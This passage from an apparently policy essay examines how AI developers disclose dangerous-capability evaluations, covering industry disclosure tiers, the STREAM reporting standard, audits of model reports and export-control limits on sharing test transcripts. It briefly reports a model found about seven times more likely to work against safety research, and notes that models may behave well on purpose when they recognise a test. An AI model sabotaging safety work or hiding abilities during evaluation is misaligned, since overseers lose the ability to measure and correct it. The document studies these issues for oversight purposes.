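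The classifier raised some false alarms on real conversations, for example about news from the Middle East, so the artificial prompts were evidently easier than actual use. The collaboration still found a practical way for two organisations to test a tool together without giving each other access to their records. The public learned nothing from it about how much knowledge of nuclear weapons the models contained.

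### A proposal for reporting dangerous abilities to the government

In mid-2024, a researcher who found a dangerous ability in a model had no obvious official to tell. That June, policy researchers drawing on interviews with 66 experts proposed a system of coordinated disclosure, adapted from the way security researchers report software flaws. Company staff, contractors or independent researchers would send their findings to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious cases to the agencies and companies that could reduce the danger, ideally before the public heard of it. The researchers estimated that the coordinator's office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

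They also identified legal risks for the people who report. Someone whose prompts lead a model to produce nuclear secrets might face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, although it is unclear how those laws apply to AI. Confirming a result can be a crime too, for example if the only way to verify a model's design for an illegal drug is to make the drug. Employees and contractors lacked whistleblower protection, and many had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies feared that their trade secrets would leak and did not know whether sharing results with competitors would break antitrust law.

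President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did require developers to report certain test results to BIS. The policy researchers doubted the order's legal basis because it relied on a power the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Coordinated disclosure would have given officials early warning, but it was less suited to checking a developer's claim that a model is safe. Reports would have described the size and scope of the testing but left out fine-tuning techniques (methods of extra training) to protect trade secrets. These techniques can be an important part of elicitation.

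### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, published an *Issue Brief* with guidance on disclosing biological evaluations. It sorts their details into three tiers. Some details go to the public, and others go only to trusted networks, which may include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, important suppliers and third-party facilitators. The most sensitive stay with the developer and the few others who need them to reduce the danger, such as a government agency.

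| Detail | Audience | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | Without hazardous parts of the threat model |
| Scientific field | Public | The developer may withhold the sub-field |
| General method | Public | Includes one example question, with hazardous details removed |
| Method of a public benchmark | Public | In full |
| Participants' background | Public | Includes their expertise in biology and experience with the AI |
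| Models tested* | Public | Without drawing attention to especially vulnerable models |
| Example tasks* | Public | Harmless examples only |
| Method of analysis* | Public | Without details that could help misuse |
| Main findings* | Public | Includes accuracy, risk level and human baseline |
| Results on public benchmarks | Public | In full |
| Limitations | Public | Includes statistical power and biases in the data |
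| Complete threat models* | Trusted networks | Mostly private for the gravest threats |
| Detailed methods | Trusted networks | May include sensitive or proprietary material |
| Detailed interpretation of results* | Trusted networks | Some of it may be public in general terms |
| Elicitation ("model enhancements")* | Trusted networks | The public may learn the hours spent and general principles |
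| Specific vulnerabilities* | Almost nobody | Wider sharing after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months |
| Training data | Almost nobody | The developer may say publicly what it excluded |
| Private test datasets | Almost nobody | Sometimes shared through trusted networks |

The asterisks mark eight items whose audience may depend on the result. For instance, if a test finds a serious weakness in an unreleased model, the public report may omit even the model's name. The Forum is more willing to name a model that is already public, because outside security experts can then help with the problem.

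A report that included everything in the public tier would give the risk level before and after safeguards, and how well people had done on the same tasks. But someone who wanted to dispute the conclusion would need the complete threat model, the detailed methods and the developer's interpretation of the results, all of which go to trusted networks.

The experts whom the Forum consulted disagreed about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their methods so that others could reproduce the results. The objection was that the same details could draw attention to dangerous abilities and help people misuse a model. The Forum found too little agreement to put elicitation in the public tier, so it followed its cautious default and favoured restriction. As a compromise, it suggested that developers could publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as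 whether the model had tools.

Hours are a weak measure because a skilled team may achieve more in a day than an unskilled team does in a month. General principles would help readers more. For example, OpenAI disclosed that testers gave the model no tools in its GPT-4 study, so readers know that the score may be too low.

The companies that wrote these tiers are also supposed to follow them. The Forum presents the tiers as its member firms' preliminary thinking, drawn from discussions with experts, and calls the recommendations "general rather than absolute". It gives both commercial and safety reasons for withholding training data and some test material, so a reader who notices a gap can't tell which kind of reason applies. The members can also largely decide whom to trust, and a critic outside their networks gets only the public tier. Most of the placements still seem sensible, since few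 people would want a developer to publish a working method of misuse before blocking it. STREAM, a later standard for model reports, came from a wider group of researchers.

The Forum did not mention export law. Its trusted networks could easily include foreign researchers and agencies, and sending them unpublished technical details may require a licence. The biosecurity board ran into this problem with the H5N1 papers in 2012.

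OpenAI has since taken a similar position in its biodefence plans, where it promises to publish "high-level findings and lessons" if doing so creates no information hazards.

### Whether claims of inability need more openness

Some of the experts argued that developers should disclose more in every category when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model can't help an attacker, publishing the details of its tests should be less risky, and outsiders need those details to check the claim. A developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level.

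Claims that a model can do something should be treated differently from claims that it can't, because a single success proves an ability, while proving its absence requires testers to rule out that better prompts, tools or extra training would have worked. Shevlane and colleagues call an ability that researchers have missed in this way a "capability overhang", and warn that a model might also behave well on purpose because it recognises a test. Developers also have a motive to accept a negative result, since it usually lets them release a model with fewer safeguards.

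A negative result makes an evaluation's transcripts safer to release, but does much less to reduce the risk of releasing the other evaluation materials. OpenAI's GPT-4 study came close to finding the model incapable, yet OpenAI still withheld the tasks and the rubric. That was reasonable, because research tasks covering each stage of making a weapon are dangerous however badly the model does on them, as are answer keys and detailed threat models. Elicitation methods that fail on one model may succeed on a stronger one a year later.

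Easy public tests are a partial way around this. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, though a high score doesn't show that it could help. If a model fails such a test despite strong elicitation, outsiders can repeat the test without seeing anything dangerous. This only works while models are weak. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, already beat the average expert score of 22.1 percent on SecureBio's virology test, so the test could no longer support a claim that newer models lacked the skill.

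Many results also fall between ability and inability. In a small controlled study from the same period, Anthropic found that its latest model gave novices some help with weapons-related tasks, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Expert testers reached mixed conclusions. If how much a developer discloses depends on whether the model has the ability, the developer has to decide whether it does in cases like this, and can choose the answer that lets it publish less.

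Readers may also be able to infer a result from what a developer leaves out, as Flyorov did in 1942 when nuclear physicists stopped publishing. If a company always names the sub-field of biology it tested and then stops, it reveals that something happened in that testing. Developers could reduce this problem by deciding before they run a test what they will publish.

A more serious problem arises once a developer admits that a model is dangerous. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will keep attackers from using the dangerous ability, which is as hard to prove as the claim that a model lacks the ability. Much of the evidence about weaknesses in those safeguards belongs in the Forum's most restricted tier. The case for disclosing more about how developers conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability is sound, especially for elicitation, but it doesn't justify less scrutiny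 of models that have crossed a threshold. The public may have to see less about those models, so it matters more that independent reviewers can see the rest.

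## What published evaluation reports leave out

Most people who want to judge an AI safety claim have only the developer's model report to go on. Since mid-2025, several outside groups have reviewed these reports and listed what is missing. Some of the omissions protect dangerous knowledge, but many are ordinary facts that would not help an attacker, such as the number of questions in a test or human experts' score on it.

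### What STREAM requires

The most detailed standard for judging model reports is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and the AI companies. It covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a defined scoring method. It doesn't cover red teaming or uplift trials, though many of the same points apply to them. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, and most of them have little to do with anything hazardous.

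| Group (number of criteria) | What the report should contain | What safety could justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The threat and ability in question, the scores that would show the ability is present or absent, one example question with an answer | Parts of the threat model and of the example |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, how far graders agreed | Hazardous parts of the rubric |
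| Elicitation (3) | Model version, safeguards active during the test, techniques used to draw out the model's ability | Techniques that would also work for an attacker |
| Model performance (3) | Typical or best scores, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions | Very little |
| Human or other baseline (5) | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how hard they tried, or why there is no human comparison | Very little |
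| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, a forecast for coming models, time spent on the results before release, notable disagreements | Details of specific weaknesses |

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. For example, a developer gets half a point for the number of questions just by stating how many the model was given. If those questions came from a longer test, the developer must also state the length of that test and how it chose the subset to get the full point. The selection method matters because choosing the hardest questions can make a model look weak.

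All of this has to be in the model report. If a benchmark's paper includes expert scores and the developer doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit. This is strict, since readers could look the scores up, but few will do that for a dozen tests, and scores for a private test aren't available anywhere else.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can run a poor test and still get full marks if a reader could tell from the report that the test was poor.

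One way developers can keep hazardous details out of a report without losing points is to black out part of an example question. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question that keeps the outline of the task but removes the sensitive terms, with a note giving the number of steps removed and their rough length. The example also includes its difficulty rank, near the middle of the test, so a reader learns what kind of work the model had to do without learning how to do it.

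The other way is an attestation, in which the developer gives the withheld details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party makes a statement about them in the model report. Readers still don't see the evidence, but they no longer have to rely on the developer alone. The attestation's value depends on what the statement covers. A statement that the party received the elicitation methods is much weaker than a statement that it judged them strong enough to reveal the model's full ability.

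### Three model reports against the standard

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues compared three reports from that spring with STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the results overstate how well the industry as a whole reports its evaluations. The reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to meet it.

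Two analysts scored most of the tests separately and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. The three had also helped to write STREAM, so they already believed in the criteria they were applying.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, because a test normally has either human or automated graders, so 23 are left to compare. At least one report fully met eight of them for at least one test, and partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven at all.

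The results for any single test were worse than this. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory-methods test, and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues single out three of the items missing from every report, including an example question. Attackers could learn something from a real question about weapons, but redaction removes most of that risk, and OpenAI had already printed a redacted example in its 2024 study of GPT-4. The omission matters most for private tests. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included 33 private "bioweapons knowledge questions", and readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, even though a high score on one is much more worrying than on the other.

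The reports also lacked full details of elicitation. The companies have a better excuse for this omission, because the methods could help attackers or competitors. But some details, such as how many attempts the model got at each question, are hardly secret. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing what is safe and having a third party confirm that the rest followed good practice.

No report stated what evidence would have led the company to the opposite conclusion, though it is hard to see how disclosing this would be hazardous. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for many individual tests, but neither explained what combination of results would have led to a different risk level. Without that explanation, a company can decide what the scores mean after seeing them. Reed and colleagues accept that a young science needs room for judgment, so they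 ask companies only to indicate in advance what evidence would change their conclusion, and companies could revise this later.

Some reports left out other details that another company's report included. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and left out human scores, so readers could see steady improvement but little else. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the expert score for their versions of that test but, unlike Google DeepMind, gave no margins of error. If one company can safely publish a detail about a test, another can't easily claim that the same detail is too dangerous to publish.

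The o3 report shows how much a test's format can affect the results. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one right answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent, so o3 seemed to be no better at virology. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so this wasn't concealment. But OpenAI did not warn in the report that the easier format might hide a difference, though it did explain the change to another test it had altered.

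### Missing tests, unclear thresholds and weak commitments

Some developers publish no results to audit. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a June review for the research group Epoch AI, looked at eight companies and found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had tested for biological risk. That August, xAI published a report on its Grok 4 model with scores on several biology and chemistry benchmarks.

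The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades the companies, included that report in its 2025 comparison of eight developers. It still found nothing about biological, chemical or cyber tests from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Meta stated that experts had assessed whether its Llama 4 model could help with such weapons, but gave no method, scope or risk level. Anthropic was among the better reporters, but its tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered biology and not chemistry, according to the institute, an omission that readers could discover.

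A company can say whether it tested for biological risk without helping attackers, so fear of helping them can't explain complete silence. When a company says nothing, readers can't tell whether it tests and hides the results or never tests, and these cases call for different responses from a regulator.

Even published results can be impossible to interpret. Ho and Berg cite Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored about 25 percent, and Anthropic seemed to treat a fivefold improvement, to about 125 percent, as the sign of significant extra risk. The report didn't give the range of possible scores. If they stop at 100 percent, no model could reach the threshold, though it may be sensible if scores can go higher. Anthropic could reasonably keep the scoring rubric secret, because it may list the steps that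 matter most, but disclosing the maximum score wouldn't reveal those steps. Ho and Berg conclude that information hazards are "unlikely to be the full story".

They also found that the tests readers can inspect were becoming the least useful. Models had already outperformed human experts on most of the publicly described biology benchmarks, so those tests could no longer show that a model was safe. Safety decisions therefore depend more on harder private tests and human trials, which developers describe in the least detail. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to put stronger safeguards on Opus 4, because the published evidence was too thin to rule out the danger.

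The companies' safety frameworks, their policies for handling severe risks, seem unlikely to supply what the test reports lack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies in December 2025 for SaferAI, a French nonprofit, against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

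These scores measure written commitments, not how well a company tests. But a test result can be interpreted only against a standard, and the frameworks rarely supply one. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development. Stating these limits and commitments more precisely would not help anyone build a weapon. Companies may have good reasons for being vague, including real uncertainty about the technology and a wish to keep options open, but those reasons concern science or convenience rather than security.

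### Newer audits

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 audit from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared that system card with four earlier Anthropic reports and with others from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, some on a very large computing budget, and some on settings that customers can't get through the API. In some cases, there could be a security reason for keeping the software private, but a large computing budget is not a secret, and a developer can state what it spent.

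Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that its earlier reports had included. The change has no obvious safety reason. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

Simula's sharpest criticism is of how Anthropic presented a result it did publish. Tests by UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to work against safety research when given the chance. Simula objects that Anthropic gave this finding little prominence beneath a reassuring headline, and it found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5. A checklist like STREAM would miss most of this, because it gives developers credit for including a fact and can do little about where they put it.

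The same audit criticised a background safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without notice to the user. An outside tester who ran such a task on the public model might have attributed the low score to limited ability rather than to the safeguard. Anthropic later updated the report to describe a different safeguard, which switches to one of its Opus models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies using evidence up to early June. On risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The seven expert graders considered, among other things, how openly each company disclosed its elicitation, and credited the top three with documenting how they tested versions of their models that don't refuse requests.

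None of the nine had run an uplift trial on the flagship model in the index, although Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview does list two. A missing trial is a gap in testing that better reporting wouldn't fill. The institute admits that it often can't tell gaps in testing from gaps in reporting, because companies control what outsiders see. A low grade may therefore reflect poor testing or good testing that the company hasn't disclosed.

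### How a refusal count can change a conclusion

An omission that seems harmless can mislead. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its model 100 questions about dangerous biology. The model gets 40 right and 45 wrong, and refuses the other 15. Human experts average 50 percent on the same questions. The developer counts the refusals as failures and publishes only the 40 percent score.

For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is roughly

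1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.40 and *n* = 100, the margin of error is about 10 points. The model's score therefore lies between roughly 30.4 and 49.6 percent, and the top of that range is just below the experts' score. A developer could fairly write that the model falls short of expert level.

Without the refusals, the model's score is 40 out of 85, or 47 percent. With fewer questions, the margin of error grows slightly, to about 11 points, which gives a range of about 36 to 58 percent. The experts' score of 50 percent is well inside that range, so the test no longer rules out expert-level knowledge.

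| Treatment of the 15 refusals | Score | Approximate range | Does it rule out expert level (50%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 40% | 30–50% (just under 50) | Yes, barely |
| Leave them out | 47% | 36–58% | No |

The second figure may be too high or too low, because the model probably refused the questions that looked most dangerous, and its accuracy on those may differ from its accuracy on the rest. If it had answered every question, it would have scored 40 percent with all the refused questions wrong and 55 percent with all of them right. A reader who isn't given the refusal count can't work out these limits, and sees only the 40 percent, with no reason to suspect any uncertainty beyond the usual margin.

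For a claim about what the model can do, the better remedy is to rerun the test on a version that doesn't refuse. STREAM requires developers to state which safeguards were active, so readers at least know to ask about refusals. A version without safeguards can still give misleading results. McCaslin and colleagues point out that such versions sometimes score lower than the ordinary model, perhaps because the training that removed the refusals also damaged other abilities.

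The number of questions matters as much as the treatment of refusals. Anthropic's private bioweapons test has 33 questions. If a model scores around 40 percent on a test of that length, the margin of error is about 17 points, and the result can't rule out expert-level performance however the developer counts refusals. With 400 questions the margin would be under 5 points, but readers can't tell which margin applies if a report gives only the score. The experts' average also has a margin of error, which could be wide if only a handful of experts took the test.

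An attacker learns nothing about biology from knowing whether a sample size was 15 or 100. Anyone with an account can already see that the model refuses some questions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a proposal on what companies should show outside evaluators, similarly separates these facts from sensitive ones. It puts sample sizes and margins of error in a middle level of disclosure, and transcripts and full internal reports in the highest.

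### The developers' reply

Developers respond that publishing details helps attackers and spoils tests. McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company promises to publish key information about evaluations, "not including sensitive details". The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are based on the same concern.

This reply is convincing for some details. A working elicitation method is dangerous to publish, and so is a score broken down by topic, because an attacker could use it to learn where the model is most useful. Developers could add that harmless details may become dangerous in combination, as the government argued about the hydrogen-bomb article. That could be true of a test's contents, such as its sub-field, its tasks and the score on each. Sample sizes, refusal counts and agreement between graders don't become dangerous when combined, because they describe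 how the developer measured and contain no biological information.

Developers are also right to worry that publishing questions could spoil a test, since the questions are expensive to replace. But publishing one example exposes very little of the test, and the developer can leave that question out of later runs.

Developers document even their harmless tests poorly, which suggests that hazards don't explain most of the gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of which test ordinary abilities such as mathematics and coding. It found that 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one of the few settings someone would need to run the test again, such as the limit on the length of an answer or how much randomness the model had in choosing its words.

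The researchers also looked at 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outside group had reported results. The outside groups supplied 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. The collection may have missed some settings that were published in a paper or a code file, so the actual rates are probably higher. They would have to be much higher before safety looked like the main reason for the omissions. Habit, haste and the absence of any penalty for leaving things out are likelier explanations.

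Those settings affect the scores. Only 1.8 percent of the pairings in the collection had results from more than one party. In just over half of 181 groups where several organisations reported the same measure, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold. A private biology test usually comes with one score from one company, and there is no reason to think that score is more stable than these were.

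A more practical objection is that reporting takes time. Companies write model reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams contributing, and completing a 28-item checklist for every benchmark sounds like a burden. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for each criterion and found that a few sentences were often enough. Evaluators also have most of the facts by the time a test is over, such as the number of questions, which they need for grading.

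STREAM relies on an independent party to vouch for the remaining details, which really are dangerous. As of June 2026, few such parties were in place. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered payment to outside testers. Some testers do publish independently of the developers. SecureBio, for example, has released its own reports on models it assessed before launch, including GPT-5.5. If the independent party is foreign, an American developer may also need an export licence to share the details with it.

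## How export-control law reaches a safety evaluation

A developer that wants a foreign expert to check a dangerous test result first has to work out whether showing the expert that result counts as an export. In December 2025, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that American safety evaluations may break export law even when an American company runs them in good faith and sends nothing abroad. Many leading biosecurity experts come from places such as Canada, Britain and EU countries. Under the deemed-export rule, a technical conversation with one of them in a San Francisco office can count as an export.

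Bloomfield and colleagues think this leaves a company with three bad choices. It can delay its product while it waits for a licence, restrict the test to Americans and lose some expertise, or go ahead and risk penalties. Because of competition, a company usually has only a few weeks to finish an evaluation, but a first licence takes a month or more.

The prompts, the test protocol, the final analysis and the later work to repair weak safeguards may each contain controlled information. If the people involved come from several countries, one round of testing could require several authorisations from both BIS and DDTC.

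OpenAI had made a similar complaint five weeks earlier. In October, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office to ask that BIS and DDTC issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports related to safety work in CBRN and "other sensitive domains". A general authorisation would let the company make a whole class of transfers without applying for each one. He asked the agencies, failing that, to confirm that companies needed no such authorisation, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't sure how far the law applied to its tests. The request is one bullet point in an eleven-page letter mostly about electricity, factories and permits, and it includes no example of a test that a licence had delayed or prevented.

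### One transcript and three colleagues

Suppose a developer in San Francisco gives a new model a long biological task and the model succeeds. Part of the transcript explains how to produce a pathogen on the EAR's control list, in more detail than any published source. The company wants an American, a Briton and a Brazilian on its staff to grade the transcript. The Briton and the Brazilian are on ordinary work visas, and neither has ever held another citizenship.

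The company first has to decide whether export law controls the passage, and most biology falls outside it. In the January 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, the licence rule for listed pathogens and toxins covers technology for "production and/or disposal". A passage about how a disease spreads would probably not need a licence.

The passage may also not count as published, even though the model learned from public text. The Law Reform Institute's article in Just Security gives two reasons. A model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that no source contains, and its answer to a prompt goes to one user, not to the public. A passage that only repeats a textbook would still be exempt.

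Neither the EAR nor the ITAR stops the company from showing the transcript to the American grader, because no foreign person receives it.

If the passage falls under the EAR, the British grader can probably read it too. Before December 2023 the company would have needed a licence, because the EAR required one to send this technology to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) dropped the requirement for members of the Australia Group, on the ground that they have effective export controls of their own. In 2021 the bureau had approved about 1,000 applications to send listed pathogens, toxins and related technology to these countries, and had denied none. Because of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the old rule still applies to two toxins, so the company would need a licence to show the British grader a passage explaining how to produce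 either of them.

Brazil takes part in the international groups that control missile and nuclear exports, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's country table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021), does not list it as a member of the Australia Group. The company therefore needs a licence before the Brazilian grader can read the passage. Under the Bureau's policy, officials would consider whether the release would make a material contribution to a chemical or biological weapon. They would also consider other factors, including the stated purpose, Brazil's record on non-proliferation and whether the recipient can store the information securely. A grader at a company with good security seems a reasonable candidate for a licence, but the decision would probably come after the test had ended.

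The EAR also include exceptions that allow certain exports without a licence. One, License Exception GOV, lets a company send controlled technology to a foreign government agency that works with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation, provided the agency uses it for official purposes. This exception might cover UK AISI but would not cover a Brazilian employee of a private company.

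The ITAR apply if the passage concerns an agent that someone designed or modified for military purposes. The ITAR exempt some transfers to Britain, Canada and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these exemptions leave out controlled information about biological agents. The company would therefore need DDTC's authorisation for the British grader as well as the Brazilian one. Even an informal conversation about how the model could help with such an agent might count as an export.

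| Grader | EAR: most listed pathogens and toxins | EAR: the two toxins under stricter control | ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | No licence | No licence | No authorisation |
| British | No licence | Licence | Authorisation |
| Brazilian | Licence | Licence | Authorisation |

These answers can change with the grader's citizenship or immigration status. If the Brazilian grader became a Canadian citizen, the company could show them most EAR-controlled passages without a licence. Under the ITAR text that CustomsMobile reproduces, though, the release would count as an export to Brazil as well as Canada. If the grader had a green card, the company would not need a licence under either set of rules.

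The wait for a licence should matter less for regular staff than Bloomfield and colleagues' three choices suggest, because the company could apply for a multi-year authorisation for its Brazilian grader long before the next test. The delay matters more when a developer wants an outside specialist for one urgent question. Any early application is also awkward, because the company has to describe the technology it wants to share, but nobody knows what the model will write until the test is over.

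Sorting the transcripts also takes time. According to the Law Reform Institute, an expert typically needs hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled. At two hours each, 1,000 transcripts would keep one specialist busy for about a year. Companies can set aside the transcripts in which the model failed or wrote nothing technical, but many will find it easier to treat the whole folder as controlled and keep foreign colleagues out of it.

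### Liability and internal controls

The American grader still has one rule to consider. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the president to control what US persons do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the Bureau of Industry and Security amended the EAR in 2021 to implement this. The restrictions in eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* apply to activities that other licence requirements don't reach. They cover "support" for weapons work anywhere in the world. The bureau's definition of support includes any service or employment that someone knows "may assist or benefit" such work.

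Bloomfield and colleagues describe an American tester who gets a model to set out steps towards a biological weapon and then wonders whether this counts as assisting with the weapon's design. They think it should not, because testing a model is very different from making a weapon. That is surely the better reading, since the rule depends on what a person knows, and a safety tester normally knows of no weapons programme that the test would help. But BIS had not said so when Bloomfield and colleagues wrote, and a researcher may reasonably want more than a law professor's opinion before running a test that could in theory lead to prison.

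*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers as a tool of governance, puts the maximum penalties under export law at $300,000 per civil violation and 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. The fine is trivial for a large developer, so the threat of prison for individual staff probably does more to make its lawyers cautious.

When an employee hands a transcript to a foreign colleague, the company has plainly released it. It is less clear who the exporter is when a foreign user types a question into a public model and gets a controlled answer. Writers at the Law Reform Institute argue that the company is the exporter, at least if it both built and runs the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. On their view, the company could face civil liability even if the user tricked the model. A 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats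 it as an unsettled question whether a model's reply is an export at all.

Universities and defence contractors handle controlled information under a technology control plan, and the institute's paper recommends the same for AI companies. Under such a plan, an organisation screens staff, restricts and logs access to files, secures rooms and computers, trains employees in the rules and audits the results. In the San Francisco office, the company would keep the transcript in a folder that only the American and British graders could open, and could later prove who had read it. The plan doesn't authorise anything, however, so the Brazilian grader would still need a licence.

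Locking the folder also does little if the Brazilian grader can use the model. Versions inside a company may be more capable than the public one and may lack its safeguards, so an employee could ask for the same passage and get it. A thorough plan has to log and limit use of the model too. That is a large burden in an industry where, according to an article in Lawfare, up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad, though the share who are foreign persons is lower because many will have become citizens or permanent residents.

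### When publishing is easier than sharing

Under the EAR's publication exclusion, the Brazilian grader could read the transcript without a licence if the developer posted it on an open website, but the developer would need a licence to show it to the grader at work before then. The August 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* does not require the developer to ask BIS for approval to publish. The intention to publish also matters. A developer could probably send a draft to a Brazilian co-author without a licence if it planned to submit the transcript to a journal, but it would need a licence if it planned to keep the transcript secret.

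The exemption for fundamental research has a similar gap. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2021) exempts results that researchers intend to publish, but a note excludes controlled technology they are given for the research. A university team could freely share its findings about a model but still need a licence before letting a foreign member read the developer's controlled question set.

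The ITAR mostly avoid the paradox because they also restrict publication. A developer that can't tell which set of rules covers a transcript would take a legal risk by posting it, in addition to the obvious danger.

The Commerce Department could also narrow the EAR's exemption. *Using export controls to reduce biorisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the department can restrict even the publication of some biological information, and can do so faster than Congress or the courts. The exception for firearm files is a precedent, but a ban on publishing written explanations would invite a First Amendment challenge. The post's claim that courts can hardly review such decisions also seems too strong after the encryption cases.

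A responsible developer is unlikely to publish working instructions for producing a pathogen just to avoid paperwork. In practice, the paradox burdens private review, as it did in 2012, when export law complicated plans to share the H5N1 details. Since the 2023 change, the burden has been small for British reviewers of most EAR-controlled material, but it remains high for reviewers from countries outside the Australia Group and for any foreign reviewer of ITAR data.

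### Testing models for military technical data

The Law Reform Institute's test of publicly available models from four American developers suggests that such models can produce controlled output. The institute worked with an expert who used to help DDTC decide which items fall under the ITAR. They asked the models plain questions, without trying to bypass the safeguards, and judged whether the answers would probably count as technical data.

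All the models produced information that was probably controlled, but the result is only a proof of concept. Nobody built anything from the answers to see whether they were right, and a confident, wrong answer is much less dangerous than a correct one. The institute and its expert judged the information "probably controlled", and DDTC might have disagreed. The account in Just Security doesn't give the number of questions or how often the models produced controlled information.

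The institute withheld the categories because of an attention hazard, which doesn't apply to the number of questions. Readers also don't know whether the categories included biological agents, which limits how much the test supports the argument about biology. If plain questions can draw out controlled information, experts pushing a model as hard as they can in a biological evaluation probably can too, but the test doesn't measure how often that happens.

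### Proposed exemptions and the risk of abuse

Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and DDTC to start by issuing guidance. It would confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve the national interest, explain which licences fit them, promise answers to applications within a fixed time, and state that the limits on US persons don't require a licence for testing. This last statement would take the government almost no effort and would remove a real fear that testing needs a licence. Fixed response times would help more, but the agencies would need enough officials to meet them.

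The second proposal is a safe harbour, an exception that protects a company that meets set conditions. Approved organisations could share evaluation materials with foreign specialists without getting a licence each time. The suggested conditions include sharing only with low-risk countries, staff screening, security protocols, records that the government can inspect, and regular audits. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests at the same time, since developers usually run them together.

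The country condition would limit the proposal's effect. If "low-risk" means something like membership in the Australia Group, the EAR exception would do little for the British grader, who can already read most of the material, and nothing for the Brazilian grader. The main gain would come from the ITAR exemption. An exemption based on the reviewer's role and vetting, much as the 2017 exemptions for software flaws are based on role and purpose, would be more useful to a developer but probably harder for the agencies to accept.

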